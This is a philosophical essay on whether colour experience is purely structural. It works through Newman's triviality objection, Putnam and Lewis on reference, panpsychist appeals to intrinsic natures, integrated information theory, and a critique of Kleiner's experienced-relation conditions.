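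David Lewis sets out the early steps of Carnap's construction in *Policing the Aufbau*. Carnap collects experiences into similarity circles, the largest classes in which every two members are part similar. One circle might contain all the experiences with a reddish spot near the centre of the visual field. He uses the overlaps between circles to define smaller quality classes, which should correspond to single qualities, such as one shade of crimson in one place. Chains of similar quality classes then make up a whole sense. The class for vision should have five dimensions: two for position and one each for hue, brightness and saturation.

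Nelson Goodman showed that this construction can go wrong. Lewis gives an example with four experiences. The first and second both contain a greenish spot, the second and third a brownish spot, the third and fourth a smell of skunk, and the fourth and first a cello tone. The first and third also share a fright, and the second and fourth a flute tone. Any two of the experiences are part similar, so Carnap's rule puts all four in one circle, although there is nothing that all four share. Goodman called this the difficulty of imperfect community. He also found a difficulty of companionship. If skunk smells occurred only with a greenish spot in a certain place, the experiences with the smell would all belong to the larger class of experiences with the spot, and the smell would have no circle of its own.

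Lewis thought Carnap could repair some of this. A genuine shade has many close neighbours, while a coincidental class has few or none, so we could discard, say, the 10% of classes with the fewest neighbours. He added that occasional errors would not matter much, and that nobody had worked out how often they would occur. A single relation may therefore carry more information than Goodman's examples suggest. But Chalmers takes Goodman's basic worry to be that one similarity relation is not enough to recover the full character of experience, and he describes what a structuralist could add.

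Chalmers first replaces the single relation with several, for similarity in red–green respects, in yellow–blue respects and in brightness. This may still not be enough, because if we learn only that someone has two experiences that differ in every respect, we know very little about either. Degrees of similarity help somewhat, but a whole visual field needs far more. Chalmers suggests three graded relations for every location in the field, plus further relations among these to specify whether two of them concern the same respect of colour and how close their locations are horizontally and vertically.

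He thinks it is simpler to use numbers. Each location in the visual field has two coordinates, each colour has three, and an experience is a function that assigns a colour to every location. This makes the unique hues easy to describe. Unique red, for example, is at zero on the yellow–blue axis. The structuralist still has to decide how much to say about what the coordinates measure. One compromise is to say only that three of them are colour dimensions and two are spatial, but "colour" is no more a structural notion than "redness" is.

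Newman's objection applies to descriptions that leave the relations unspecified, however many relations they include. Carnap and Goodman, by contrast, disagreed about how much we can recover from a relation we already understand.

### One pairing copies every relation

Newman's theorem applies to systems of several relations as well as to single relations. *Is Structure Not Enough* quotes him as saying that, for any collection, "a system of relations between its members can be found" with any structure that the number of members allows. The proof is the same as for one relation, except that we use a single pairing to copy every relation on the list. We can also copy relations among relations, by declaring that a copy holds between the copied relations exactly when the original holds between the original ones. The pairing is then an isomorphism for the whole list.

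The same argument applies to graded similarity. As Kleiner points out, a distance function is a relation between two qualities and a number. We leave the numbers unchanged and replace each quality with its partner.

We can apply this to the coin, key, spoon, candle, stamp and pebble, paired in that order with red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple. Red and yellow are two steps apart on the circle, so we declare the coin and the spoon two steps apart. From lightest to darkest, the hues run yellow, orange, green, red, blue, purple, so the objects run spoon, key, candle, coin, stamp, pebble. The coin, spoon, candle and stamp count as "unique". To include a link with hearing, we add six more objects to stand for six notes and copy the relation "matches" as well. If we add to the description that hue and brightness belong to one sense and pitch to another, we group the copied relations in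 the same way.

We define all the relations among the household objects from the same pairing, so the copies fit together in the same way as the original relations. For example, the unique hues have to fall in the right places on the circle, and the lightest of them has to be yellow. Satisfying many such requirements together would be a serious obstacle if we had to find the relations among the objects, say by looking at their weights and prices, instead of defining them.

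### Counting the arrangements

We can count the ways of imposing any structure W as we did for the hue circle. If W has n elements and |Aut(W)| automorphisms, the number of distinct ways to impose it on n given things is

n! / |Aut(W)|.

There are n! pairings, but some of them produce the same relations among the things. If two pairings do, then going from the elements of W to the things by one and back by the other rearranges the elements without changing any relation between them, so the rearrangement is an automorphism. Conversely, applying an automorphism to W before pairing gives the things the same relations as before. Each distinct arrangement of relations therefore comes from exactly |Aut(W)| pairings.

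| Structure on the six hues | Automorphisms | Ways to impose it on six objects |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours on the circle | 12 | 60 |
| Neighbours, with the four unique hues marked | 2 | 360 |
| Neighbours, with a strict order of brightness | 1 | 720 |

Marking the unique hues leaves only two automorphisms, the identity and the flip about the line from red to green. A brightness order rules out the flip, because the flip swaps yellow with blue, which is darker. The identity is then the only automorphism, and Kleiner notes that it remains the only one however much structure we add.

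The extra relations do help against the inverted spectrum, because they can rule out automorphisms, the rearrangements of hues that preserve every relation. On a hue circle without brightness, a turn of three places swaps red with green and keeps all neighbours together. But the same turn swaps orange, the second lightest hue, with blue, the second darkest, so it doesn't preserve the order of brightness. Once that order is included, no other hue could occupy red's position.

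But this doesn't settle which object is in red's position. Each of the six objects, including the coin, is in that position in 120 of the 720 arrangements. Adding relations has increased the number of arrangements, because a less symmetrical structure has more distinct copies. Newman's objection requires only that there is at least one arrangement, and there always is, however many relations are added.

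### Adding "causes" and "is similar to"

A structuralist could reply that a proper description of colour includes more than the existence of some relations with a certain pattern. It also includes the fact that one of these relations is similarity, or that things like ripe tomatoes cause some of the states.

Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, considered a reply like this to the much more general problem of what connects our words with what they stand for. If our theory only has to be true and fit our observations, we can reinterpret its words in many ways that meet both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives a simple example, a theory consisting of the claims that two sprinters, Bolt and Powell, are Jamaican and that a third, Gatlin, is not. All three claims remain true if "Bolt", "Powell" and "Gatlin" name the numbers 3, 5 and 4, and "is Jamaican"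 means "is odd".

Some philosophers hold that a word refers to whatever causes us to use it, in the right way. Putnam objected that bringing in this theory "is just adding more theory". The theory contains the word "causes", and we can reinterpret that word along with the others. The theory would help only if "causes" already stood for one definite relation, which is the kind of fact we were trying to explain. Following Wittgenstein, Putnam also suggested that someone who attends to a sensation and thinks "by 'red' I mean whatever is like this" has not thereby picked out any relation of similarity.

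If he is right, the idle disk can also satisfy the longer description. Suppose the added claims are that ripe tomatoes cause the state in red's position and ripe lemons cause the state in yellow's. We can pair tomatoes with the first memory cell and lemons with the third, and let "causes" stand for this list of pairs. Every sentence of the description is then true of the disk.

Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, credited Newman with anticipating this argument and accepted part of it. We can use a description to fix what one word refers to if our other words already refer to things. For example, a detective can introduce "Jack the Ripper" as a name for whoever committed certain murders. But we cannot introduce all our words this way at once, because any theory that doesn't contradict itself would then be true of any world with enough things in it. Lewis concluded that something other than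 our descriptions must limit what our words refer to.

Suppose this limit is causal. Putnam treats it as a requirement that our theory of causation come out true, which is easy to meet. Lewis answered that causation itself must connect words to things. If "causes" stands for a list of pairs, every sentence about causation may come out true even though the words have no causal connection to the things. Lewis himself preferred to require that words refer to natural properties. He likewise held that the properties must actually be natural, and that it is not enough for our theory of naturalness to come out true.

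A sceptic can still ask what "causation" refers to in Lewis's answer, and can question the words of every later reply in the same way. Lewis admitted that this makes the exchange impossible to win, but he pointed out that an answer can be correct even if it doesn't win the argument. He thought Putnam's view was tempting because we assume that words refer as they do only because we have decided that they should. Any such decision would be one more thing we say or think, so it really would be more theory. Lewis concluded from the paradox that reference is not entirely up to us.

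This answer seems right for sensory qualities. Requiring causation is different from requiring some relation with the same pattern as causation. The disk has a relation with that pattern, but it does not meet the requirement of causation, because tomatoes and lemons have no effect on its cells. Putnam's challenge also applies equally to all words. If it prevented "causes" from referring to causation, it would also prevent "disk" from referring to disks, and nobody could state the triviality objection.

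Putnam also thought that our words have definite meanings. He blamed the problem on the assumption that people could know exactly how to use a language and still have to find an interpretation for it. In his view, the way we use a word settles what it means. He and Lewis therefore disagreed about what gives "causes" its meaning, but they agreed that it could not stand for just any list of pairs.

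"Similar" is a harder case than "causes", because any two things are alike in some respect. For example, two memory cells that both store a 1 are similar in an ordinary sense of the word. A structuralist who requires the states to be related by similarity still has to say which kind of similarity, and cannot do so just by describing the pattern of similarities.

### What limits the damage

A collection can still be too small to have a given structure. A thermostat with only two states cannot have the structure of the six-hue circle, and linking colour to hearing requires more states for the notes. This rules out very simple systems, but not a disk with trillions of cells. People can tell only finitely many colours apart, so the infinitely many colours in Chalmers's model, whose coordinates can be any numbers between −1 and 1, seem to be a convenience of the mathematics. Even if they were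 not, the voltages in an electronic circuit can also vary continuously.

Relations whose meaning is already fixed provide a more useful limit, though each one limits only the claims made about it. Suppose we order our six objects by weight and get stamp, coin, key, spoon, pebble, candle. We match this with the order of brightness, so the stamp corresponds to yellow, the coin to orange, the key to green and so on. The claim about weight is informative because the weights could have been different. Now suppose someone adds that, under some further relation, the objects also form a circle with the hues in their usual places. This tells us nothing new, because exactly one such relation exists whatever the objects are like.

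The same thing happens with a Ramsey sentence, in which only the observational terms have a fixed meaning. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) concludes that someone who believes only the Ramsey sentence is more or less a constructive empiricist, a person who accepts only that a theory fits everything observable. A structuralist about colour who fixes the meaning of brightness but not of hue similarity is in much the same position.

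A richer structure does make a difference if we fix both relations. Of the 32,768 two-way relations on six objects, 60 form a single ring, so a relation chosen at random has about a 1 in 546 chance of being a ring. If the objects also have a definite order that must match the order of brightness, that order determines which object corresponds to which hue, and only one of the 32,768 relations then puts every hue beside its proper neighbours.

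## Intrinsic qualities as the missing ingredient

We can make a structural claim informative by specifying the relations, but also by saying more about the things they relate. Some philosophers think Newman showed that a structure must be the structure of something, and that in experience it is the structure of qualities with an intrinsic nature. On this view, a list of pairs cannot give the idle disk colour qualities, because it gives the cells only new relations.

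### From structure to intrinsic natures

Kleiner names William Seager and Godehard Brüntrup as philosophers who use Newman's problem in this way, and quotes Seager's claim that the appeal to intrinsic natures is "exactly what is required to avoid Newman's problem". Both connect it with panpsychism, the view that mind is fundamental and exists throughout the world.

Seager's argument concerns matter. Steps 1 to 3 below are the core of the version Seager published in 2006, as Stubenberg presents it in a review of *Consciousness and Its Place in Nature*. Seager adds the remaining steps in *Panpsychism, Aggregation and Combinatorial Infusion*.

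1. Physics tells us only about the relational properties of matter.
2. Intrinsic properties determine all relational properties.
3. Therefore, matter has intrinsic properties that physics does not reveal.
4. Consciousness is the one intrinsic property we know of.
5. Therefore, we ought to regard consciousness as the intrinsic ground of matter.

Seager calls the argument's assumption that everything needs an intrinsic ground "highly debatable", and notes that many people would rather accept an unknown ground that isn't mental than attribute experience to electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on panpsychism adds that even if matter needs an intrinsic nature to have its causal powers, it is far from clear why that nature should be mental. Rosenthal rejects step 1 because he thinks physics tells us about more than structure, for example mass, spin and charge.

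Brüntrup (2011), in *Panpsychism and Structural Realism*, answers that when we look closely at a property like mass, we find only a role in relating force to acceleration. His own argument starts from Newman's theorem, which he applies to the world itself instead of to our knowledge of it:

1. If the objects in the world have no intrinsic properties, nothing about them favours one system of relations over another.
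2. Every system of relations that their number allows exists among them, as a matter of mathematics.
3. So nothing would make one of these systems the structure of the concrete world.
4. But the world does have a particular structure.
5. Therefore, its objects have intrinsic properties, which ground some relations and exclude others.

Brüntrup supports the conclusion with an example from chess. The rules define each piece entirely by how it moves in relation to the others. A game can still take place because lumps of wood, which are something apart from chess, serve as the pieces. Molecules similarly carry the structures that biologists describe. But nothing lies below fundamental physics, so the structures that physicists describe have nothing to carry them unless the fundamental objects have natures of their own. Brüntrup argues that the only suitable natures we know of are the qualities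 of experience.

He allows one way to avoid Newman's theorem, which is to hold that the world contains relations but no objects. The theorem applies only to a collection of objects. Brüntrup objects that this view leaves no difference between a physical world and a mathematical one.

### The step from "not structure alone"

Brüntrup's step 5 goes beyond what Newman proved. Steps 1 to 4 show at most that something other than bare structure distinguishes the real relations from the rest, and this could be a fact about the relations themselves. Holding hands, for example, is a definite relation, but the intrinsic qualities of the people in a ring don't determine who is holding whose hand.

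Distance raises the same problem for Seager's step 2. Two exactly similar coins can lie an inch or a mile apart, so their intrinsic properties do not seem to determine the distance between them. Leibniz, who held a version of step 2, dealt with this by constructing space out of the viewpoints of mind-like substances he called monads. Few people would accept that account to save the premise. William Lycan, one of the critics in the book that Stubenberg reviews, suggests that the nature of a subatomic particle may consist entirely of its relations to other things.

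Intrinsic natures alone do not answer Newman's objection either. Our household objects have properties of their own, such as shape and material, and all 60 rings still exist among them. The same is true of the six hues, however rich their intrinsic natures are.

Intrinsic natures help only if they determine which relation we mean, and for similarity they may well do so. The similarity in shape between two coins depends on what each coin is like, whereas the distance between them does not. If red, orange and green each have an intrinsic nature, those natures determine that red is more like orange than like green. We can then say that the structure of colour experience is its structure under similarity of intrinsic nature, and that a ring that puts red beside green is wrong. So Seager's step 2 is more plausible for colour qualities than for matter in general.

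But the proposal now answers Newman by specifying a relation, and a structuralist may be able to do that without intrinsic natures. Kob describes neuroscientists who do so with patterns of brain activity, though they still have to choose among many measures of how similar two patterns are.

These arguments for panpsychism also cannot show that sensory qualities are intrinsic, because that is a premise of both. Seager can offer consciousness as the ground of matter only if it is an intrinsic property. Lycan denies this too, since he thinks the properties of experience are themselves relational.

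### What a duplicate would share

Seager gives some reasons for assuming that having an experience is an intrinsic property, roughly one that a thing has without the help of anything else. An exact duplicate of Seager that sprang into existence would not be an uncle or own a Volvo, because those properties depend on other things, but it would weigh what he weighs and have experiences like his. The same would be true of Seager if he were the only thing that had ever existed, provided his brain kept working.

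This is a good argument against the view that the red of an experience consists in a relation to tomatoes. It is much weaker against structuralists, who think that red consists in relations to other qualities the same person can have. A duplicate of Seager would have a duplicate of his whole brain, with all the same possible colour states related in the same ways. So Seager's experiences could be intrinsic to him as a whole even if the red in them were entirely relational. To test the structuralist claim, we would have to imagine a creature with red and no other colour quality. Believers in intrinsic natures think such a creature is possible and structuralists don't, but most people's intuitions about it are probably not firm enough to decide between them.

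Even the claim about the whole person is open to question. Theodore Sider, whose argument Seager discusses, points out that a large part of a rock is not a rock, although it would be one if we chipped the rest away. Whether something is a rock therefore depends partly on what surrounds it. Consciousness looks similar, because a person's brain minus 100,000 scattered neurons could support a conscious person if it existed alone, but we don't want to say that it already supports a second person inside the first. Sider concludes that being conscious is not an intrinsic property. Seager prefers to answer by treating consciousness like mass. The parts of a rock all have mass, but each part contributes its mass to the whole, so we do not count it twice.

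### Mary and the structure of colour

Anyone who rejects the ontic claim, as Negro (2025) does in *Three arguments against metaphysical structuralism in consciousness research*, needs a reason that does not assume intrinsic qualities. The best-known candidate is Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every scientific fact about colour vision. Jackson argued that she would still learn something new when she first saw red.

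Chalmers applies the Mary example to structure, arguing that she could learn any mathematical or structural fact about the state people are in when they see roses and still not know what it is like to see them. Telling her that certain numbers give positions on phenomenal dimensions, or even that these are dimensions of colour, would not help. Telling her that one of them measures redness would help if she somehow already knew what redness was like, but then the description would no longer be structural. Chalmers concludes that some truths about experience do not follow from the truths about its structure, so the purely structural account is false.

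Mary's problem differs from Newman's. Suppose we tell her exactly which relation orders the colours, by giving her the similarity judgments of a thousand people and a complete account of how their brains produce them. She then knows much more than how many colour qualities there are, so Newman's objection no longer applies, but she seems no closer to knowing what red is like. Specifying the relation can therefore make a structural claim non-trivial without satisfying those who think structure leaves something out.

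The doubtful step in the Mary argument is the inference from what she can work out to what exists. A person can know a great deal about water without knowing that it is H₂O, even though it is. Perhaps Mary likewise knows all about red under a structural description and lacks only the familiar way of thinking about it. Brüntrup, following Chalmers, thinks the comparison fails because experiences are what they appear to be. Anything that feels like pain is pain, whereas something can look and taste like water without being water.

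This reply proves less than it seems to, because even if we cannot be wrong that we are in pain, we may not know what being in pain consists in. Similarly, the weight of Clark's bag of groceries seems to belong to the bag alone but depends on the earth. The argument from Mary is convincing only if having an experience reveals the nature of its qualities, not just that they are present.

Some structuralists do not accept that Mary learns a new fact. Chalmers suspects that Carnap would have dismissed the supposed new knowledge as meaningless. Chalmers finds it harder to see why anyone would hold the epistemic claim about sensory qualities without the ontic one. Physicists might never discover the intrinsic natures of particles, but if red has an intrinsic nature, people who see red plausibly know it. Chalmers is more sympathetic to structuralism as a method, because Mary can do much of the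 science of colour experience from her room, just as human scientists can study senses that only other animals have.

*Not All Structure and Dynamics Are Equal* suggests that a richer notion of structure might close the gap between physical descriptions and experience. The paper leaves open whether this would help physicalists, because they might have to admit that the usual concepts of physical science cannot fully describe some systems. Someone could presumably describe this richer structure to Mary as well.

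### Structure that we do not notice

In *Structural qualia*, Loorits (2014) explains how a quality could be structural and still seem simple. He relies on a hypothesis by the neuroscientists Francis Crick and Christof Koch that each aspect of conscious experience depends on an essential node, a small group of probably 100 to 1,000 neurons. When the node for red becomes active enough, the person consciously sees red. The activity also spreads to many connected nodes, which carry associations with red things from the person's past or the species' evolution.

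None of these other nodes becomes active enough to make its association conscious. But their combined activity affects the parts of the brain that plan behaviour, so the person can tell that red has a rich and specific character without being able to pick out anything that contributes to it. Loorits identifies the quality with this network of associations. Red and green seem indescribably different because their networks differ in ways we can't consciously access.

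Loorits's best evidence from experience is an example from Daniel Dennett. A low note on a guitar sounds simple at first, but after listening to each of its overtones separately, we can hear them in the note. Loorits thinks we then understand why the note sounds like a guitar. He predicts that a future device could do something similar for red by making its most important associations conscious, and he accepts that a quality no such device could break down would be evidence against his theory.

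The guitar note shows that a quality can seem simple when it isn't, which is a problem for anyone who relies on how red seems. But it does not show that a quality can consist entirely of structure, because each overtone has a sound of its own. Loorits replies that the components had no qualities until they became conscious. Even if that is true, hearing the overtones is not an example of components without qualities making up a quality. And the training may replace one experience with another rather than reveal what the first was made of.

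Newman's objection does not apply to Loorits's theory, because its nodes are linked by actual neural connections, and a list of pairs on a disk contains none. Loorits calls his account fully structural, but he counts causal relations as structure, so it is not purely structural in the sense that would make it vulnerable to Newman's objection.

### Identifying a quality and constituting it

Clark and Lyre think that relations are all there is to a quality. Much of the evidence for this view shows only that relations identify qualities, not that they constitute them. A relation identifies a quality if it distinguishes that quality from every other, and constitutes it if having the quality consists in standing in that relation. "The tallest building in the city" identifies a building, but the building would be the same if someone put up a taller one next door. Being an uncle, by contrast, consists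 in a relation to other people.

If colour space has no symmetries, its structure identifies every colour. But that leaves open whether red is the quality it is because of its position, or has that position because of what it is like. Russell took the second view of numbers in 1903. Richard Dedekind had suggested that the counting numbers are only positions in a sequence, and Russell objected that "they must be intrinsically something", and must differ from other things as colours differ from sounds.

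Some researchers who study similarity appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory, which is the branch of mathematics that studies objects and the maps between them. The lemma implies that all the maps between an object and the other objects in its category determine the object up to isomorphism. Hendren and colleagues report that the Qualia Structure programme, which the neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya helped to develop, uses the lemma to justify describing red by its relations to other experiences.

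The lemma is about identifying an object by its relations and does not imply that the object is made of them. It also cannot resolve Newman's objection, because it applies only once we have specified which maps belong to the category.

The two views disagree about what would happen if the rest of the colour space changed. If relations constitute red, red–green colour blindness affects every colour experience, as Fink, Kob and Lyre accept. If red has an intrinsic nature, a person could lose several other colour qualities and keep exactly the same red. We might ask someone who became colour-blind late in life whether lemons or tomatoes now look different, but the answer would be hard to interpret because their memory of the earlier colours might also have changed.

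Rosenthal's complaint about describing qualities one at a time also bears on this choice. If someone says that red has its position in colour space because of its intrinsic nature, we can ask what that nature is, and the only informative answers compare red with other colours. Such a nature may still exist, but it does little to explain why colour space has the shape it does.

### Which systems have the right natures?

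Intrinsic natures solve the attribution problem in principle, because a memory cell's state either has the nature of red or doesn't, regardless of any list of pairs. But we have no way of finding out which. The fruit-sorting machine has six states that respond to six hues, yet Seager thinks that even a system that told colours apart as well as he does might have no experience of colour. If so, we couldn't tell whether the machine's states have the nature of any colour, however closely we examined its wiring and behaviour.

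Panpsychism does not provide a test that distinguishes brains from idle disks. If electrons have some primitive form of experience, both are full of it. Seager stresses that panpsychists need not attribute a mind to every larger object, so they can deny that the disk as a whole experiences anything. But they need a rule for when small experiences combine into a larger one. William James described the difficulty in 1890. If twelve people each think of one word of a sentence, nobody is thereby conscious of the whole sentence, however closely they stand together.

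It is hard to see how a rule for which collections of particles have experiences could mention anything other than how the particles are arranged. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes John Searle, who calls panpsychism absurd, saying that thermostats lack "enough structure even to be a remote candidate for consciousness". But if the rule depends on structure, we need to know which structure counts and under which relations, and Newman's objection arises again. The encyclopedia also accepts that no experiment could decisively confirm or refute panpsychism.

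We could instead start from our own case. Each of us knows that at least one brain has the quality of red, and it seems reasonable to extend this to other human brains because they are so similar. The inference gets weaker as systems become less like us. A computer chip is made of different materials from a brain but shares some of its organisation, and the appeal to intrinsic natures gives us no way to decide which of these matters.

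### The intrinsic structure of integrated information theory

Tononi and his colleagues also use the word "intrinsic", but they don't contrast it with "structural". Hendren and colleagues summarise integrated information theory in the slogan that all quality is structure. In this theory, the intrinsic structure of an experience is the structure it has in itself, apart from any comparison with other experiences. The theory's proponents describe this structure by introspection where they can, and identify it with a structure of causes and effects within the system, the Φ-structure. On this view, redness has parts and relations of its own, even though it seems to have none.

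Clark holds that the similarity between red and orange is part of what makes red the quality it is. Hendren and colleagues instead hold that each has its own internal structure, and that the two are similar because those structures are alike. Likewise, they say that every experience is specific and so differs from other possible experiences, but that this difference is a consequence of what the experience is like.

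They think this gives a principled answer to Newman, because each quality now has a nature that underlies its relations to the others. As stated, this answer faces the same problem, because an internal structure is still a structure and we can copy it onto part of a disk as easily as we copied the colour circle. The theory avoids triviality because it specifies that a Φ-structure consists of actual causes and effects, not because it gives qualities natures that go beyond structure. Unlike Seager's proposal, it also gives us something to look for in a machine, though computing the Φ-structure of a real system is extremely demanding.

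For colour, where introspection is no help, Hendren and colleagues suggest turning to the similarity judgments that the Qualia Structure programme collects. One study that they cite covered 93 colours. Hendren and colleagues propose to combine such data with the theory as follows:

1. Find the groups of neurons that support colour experience.
2. Compute the part of the Φ-structure that belongs to each colour.
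3. Compare these parts with one another, and look for the feature whose similarities match people's judgments.
4. Take that feature as a guide to the hidden structure of redness.

Nobody has yet carried this out for colour. The third step needs care because these are complex mathematical objects that researchers can line up in more than one way, for example by brightness instead of hue. If researchers can try many features and keep whichever one fits, a match is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if a feature chosen using one set of colours also predicted judgments about other colours, or predicted how colour-blind people's judgments differ. Even then, similarity judgments alone would not establish that two experiences are the same, and Hendren and colleagues accept that matching similarities are necessary but not sufficient for this.

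## Requiring that the similarity be experienced

When we see red and orange side by side, we see both the colours and their similarity. We can list the pairs in the wrongly ordered ring of hues, where red is next to green and orange is next to blue, but we don't experience anything that they all share. Kleiner bases his answer to Newman on this difference. He keeps C1, which requires the elements of a structure to be qualities of experience. C2 requires only that the relation exist, and he strengthens it by also requiring something in experience to correspond to the relation.

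Kleiner wants a condition that also makes sense for animals and machines, with which we share no language for naming the relation. He therefore avoids the simpler option of naming it as experienced similarity, so his condition can state only that experience contains something of a certain kind. He considers three versions.

### Finding a counterpart in experience

Some features of experience involve several qualities at once, such as the similarity we notice between two shades of red. Kleiner calls these higher-order phenomenal properties, but they are unrelated to Rosenthal's higher-order theory, and "experienced relations" is a plainer name. Kleiner's first version, C2′, requires that each relation in the structure exist and that a different experienced relation correspond to each one.

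This requirement is no longer trivial, because listing pairs doesn't create an experience. But the wrong ring still meets it, because the ring has one relation and people experience at least one relation between colours, namely similarity. C2′ doesn't require the experienced relation to have anything to do with the one in the structure, so it excludes only structures with more relations than people experience. Kleiner thinks that a better-known answer to Newman, requiring the relation to be natural, leaves much the same gap.

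His next version, C2″, also requires the two relations to have the same arity, the number of things a relation holds between. Similarity between two shades has an arity of two, so it can't correspond to "lies between", which involves three hues. But the neighbour relation on the wrong ring also has an arity of two, as do all 32,768 two-way relations on the six hues, so they all pass.

To improve on the earlier versions, Kleiner considers changes in experience, which he calls variations. A variation replaces some qualities with others or removes them. His final version, C2‴, requires that the relation exist and that there be an experienced relation that persists through a variation exactly when the variation preserves the relation in the structure.

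Suppose someone looks at a purple patch and a red patch, which look very similar. Purple and red are the only two hues that are neighbours on both the usual circle and the wrong ring. The patches then change colour in one of three ways.

| Purple and red change to | Still neighbours on the usual circle? | Still neighbours on the wrong ring? | Still closely alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow and green | Yes | No | Yes |
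| Red and green | No | Yes | No |
| Orange and purple | No | No | No |

Close similarity persists exactly when the hues are still neighbours on the usual circle, so the usual circle passes. Close similarity doesn't follow the wrong ring, which could pass only if people experienced some other relation that red has to green, green to orange, orange to blue and so on round the ring, but that red doesn't have to orange. Nobody seems to experience such a relation.

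In the main text of his paper, Kleiner defines the counterpart of a relation as an experienced relation that persists through every change that preserves the original relation. This is too weak. We experience any two patches in view as being seen together, whatever colours they turn, so being seen together would count as a counterpart of the wrong ring. The definition in Kleiner's appendix avoids the problem by also requiring the counterpart to disappear whenever a change breaks the original relation.

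### Two structures that pass

Kleiner and Ludwig had already arrived at the same condition while looking for a definition of a "mathematical structure of conscious experience". Their main example uses a reference chip with a fixed colour and two other chips that can have any of a range of colours. They rank one colour below another if it looks less similar to the reference, and ask whether this order is a structure of experience.

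Suppose the reference chip is red and the other chips are yellow and orange. Yellow looks less similar to red than orange does. If yellow changes to green and orange to purple, the relation still holds and we still experience it, because green looks less similar to red than purple does. If yellow and orange swap places, the chip that looked less similar to red now looks more similar, so the relation no longer holds between the chips in that direction and we no longer experience it. Kleiner and Ludwig show that, for every change, the relation breaks exactly when we stop experiencing it, and conclude that the order is a structure of experience.

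The proof is easy because Kleiner and Ludwig defined the order by what people experience. It is less obvious that the relation they defined is an order. An order requires that if one colour looks less similar to the reference than a second, and the second less similar than a third, then the first looks less similar than the third. Kleiner and Ludwig accept that only experiments can show whether people's experiences always follow this rule, and assume for their example that the rule holds.

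They also find a topology in visual experience. They assume that when we see a region of the visual field, we experience the positions in it as belonging together, and this experience of unity is the counterpart of the region. The regions then form a topology if they obey the usual rules, such as that any two regions together make up another region. That rule is doubtful, because we don't obviously experience two small patches at opposite edges of the visual field as a unit. But whether it holds is at least a question about experience, which it wasn't under C1 and C2 alone.

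### Do we experience distances between colours?

Most quality spaces assign a number to each pair of colours as the distance between them. Kleiner and Ludwig argued in an earlier version of their paper, but not in the published one, that these distances are not part of the structure of experience. They gave two reasons.

One argument is that distances are real numbers, which mathematicians usually construct from infinite sequences of fractions. Kleiner and Ludwig find nothing in experience that corresponds to such sequences. This is not very convincing, because the way mathematicians construct a number doesn't determine what it can describe. They also construct whole numbers, often out of sets, and we can still see that there are three apples on a table without experiencing any sets.

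Kleiner and Ludwig's other reason is better, and applies even if we use only whole numbers. We could define the distance between two colours as the number of steps from one to the other. For this to be a structure of experience, we would have to experience two colours as a particular number of steps apart, and they doubt that we do. We experience red as more like orange than like yellow, but we don't experience red and yellow as two steps apart. If we add a hue between each pair of neighbours on the six-hue circle, red and yellow are four steps apart, though they look no less alike than before.

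If this is right, an ordinary quality space contains more than the structure of experience. The similarity judgments behind Clark's colour space reflect what people experience, but Kleiner traces the extra structure to the step where Clark turns these judgments into positions in ordinary geometrical space. This step adds exact distances and infinitely many points between the colours that people judged, and Kleiner finds no reason for it except mathematical convenience. He has a similar worry about Rosenthal's spaces, where distance is measured by counting just noticeable differences, the smallest differences a perceiver can detect.

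Quality spaces can still be useful if the argument is right, just as a map can help us even if some of its features correspond to nothing in the landscape. The argument also doesn't affect most of the evidence, because judgments that one pair of colours is more alike than another are about something people experience. When there are many colours, these comparisons usually leave little choice about where to put each one. But a claim about the exact shape of colour space has to rest on the comparisons, not the numbers. Kleiner doesn't always keep to this himself, since his paper on Newman's problem treats the distances as something people experience.

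### Structures without symmetries

Kleiner admits that his condition has difficulty with structures whose only symmetry is the identity. He explains the condition by saying that a structure's symmetries normally characterise it completely. But the order of the six hues from lightest to darkest has only the identity as a symmetry, and so does their alphabetical order. We therefore can't tell these two orders apart by their symmetries alone.

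Philosophers of physics have the same problem when they use symmetries to compare how much structure two theories attribute to the world. *On Automorphism Criteria for Comparing Amounts of Mathematical Structure* (2022) points out that, by one such criterion, an object without symmetries has at least as much structure as any other object of the same size or smaller. This would hold even for a spacetime with no symmetry as a whole but little structure in each small region.

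Kleiner offers two replies. One is that mathematicians may find a better condition, perhaps by using symmetries of parts of a structure. The other is that no harm is done, because a relation without symmetries can't have a counterpart in experience anyway. He argues for this in his appendix, where it is Lemma 2. In outline, the argument is:

1. If a relation has no symmetry except the identity, every real change of experience breaks it.
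2. Its counterpart would therefore have to disappear with every change.
3. But the relation holds between at least two pairs of qualities, and its counterpart must be present whenever we experience either pair.
4. A change from one of these pairs to the other would leave the counterpart in place, which contradicts step 2.
5. Therefore, the relation has no counterpart.

This reply would be a problem for structuralists about colour, who need a structure without symmetries to give red a position of its own. Kleiner allows several relations to rule out all the symmetries together, as long as no single relation does so alone. But "lighter than" does so alone for our six hues, and people plainly experience some colours as lighter than others, so an argument that this relation has no counterpart in experience is probably mistaken.

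### Testing the reply

Comparing Lemma 2 with the definitions in Kleiner's appendix raises an objection that he does not discuss. He defines what it is to preserve a relation for one related pair at a time. A change preserves the relation with respect to a pair if the qualities that replace the pair are also related, regardless of what would happen to the other qualities.

This makes step 1 false. Suppose someone sees a yellow patch next to an orange one, and the yellow changes to red and the orange to blue. Yellow is lighter than orange and red is lighter than blue, so the change preserves "lighter than" for this pair, and the person experiences the first patch as lighter throughout. But no symmetry of the order moves yellow to red.

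As Kleiner states the lemma, it applies only if no change preserves the relation with respect to any related pair. Yet its proof uses a change from one related pair to another, and any such change preserves the relation, so the lemma doesn't apply if such a change exists. We could stop counting these changes as variations, although Kleiner counts any transition between experiences as one. But then the proof would lose step 4, and an experienced relation that held between exactly the right pairs would meet the definition. Either way, Lemma 2 never rules out a relation.

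Kleiner and Ludwig's colour-chip example confirms this. If there are finitely many colours and no two are equally similar to the reference, "less similar to the reference than" ranks them, and such a ranking has no symmetry except the identity. Yet Kleiner and Ludwig find a counterpart for the ranking in experience.

Kleiner doesn't need the lemma, because the difficulty it was meant to answer also disappears when we check one pair at a time. We can then easily tell the order of lightness from alphabetical order. Blue comes before green in the alphabet, but we don't experience blue as lighter than green.

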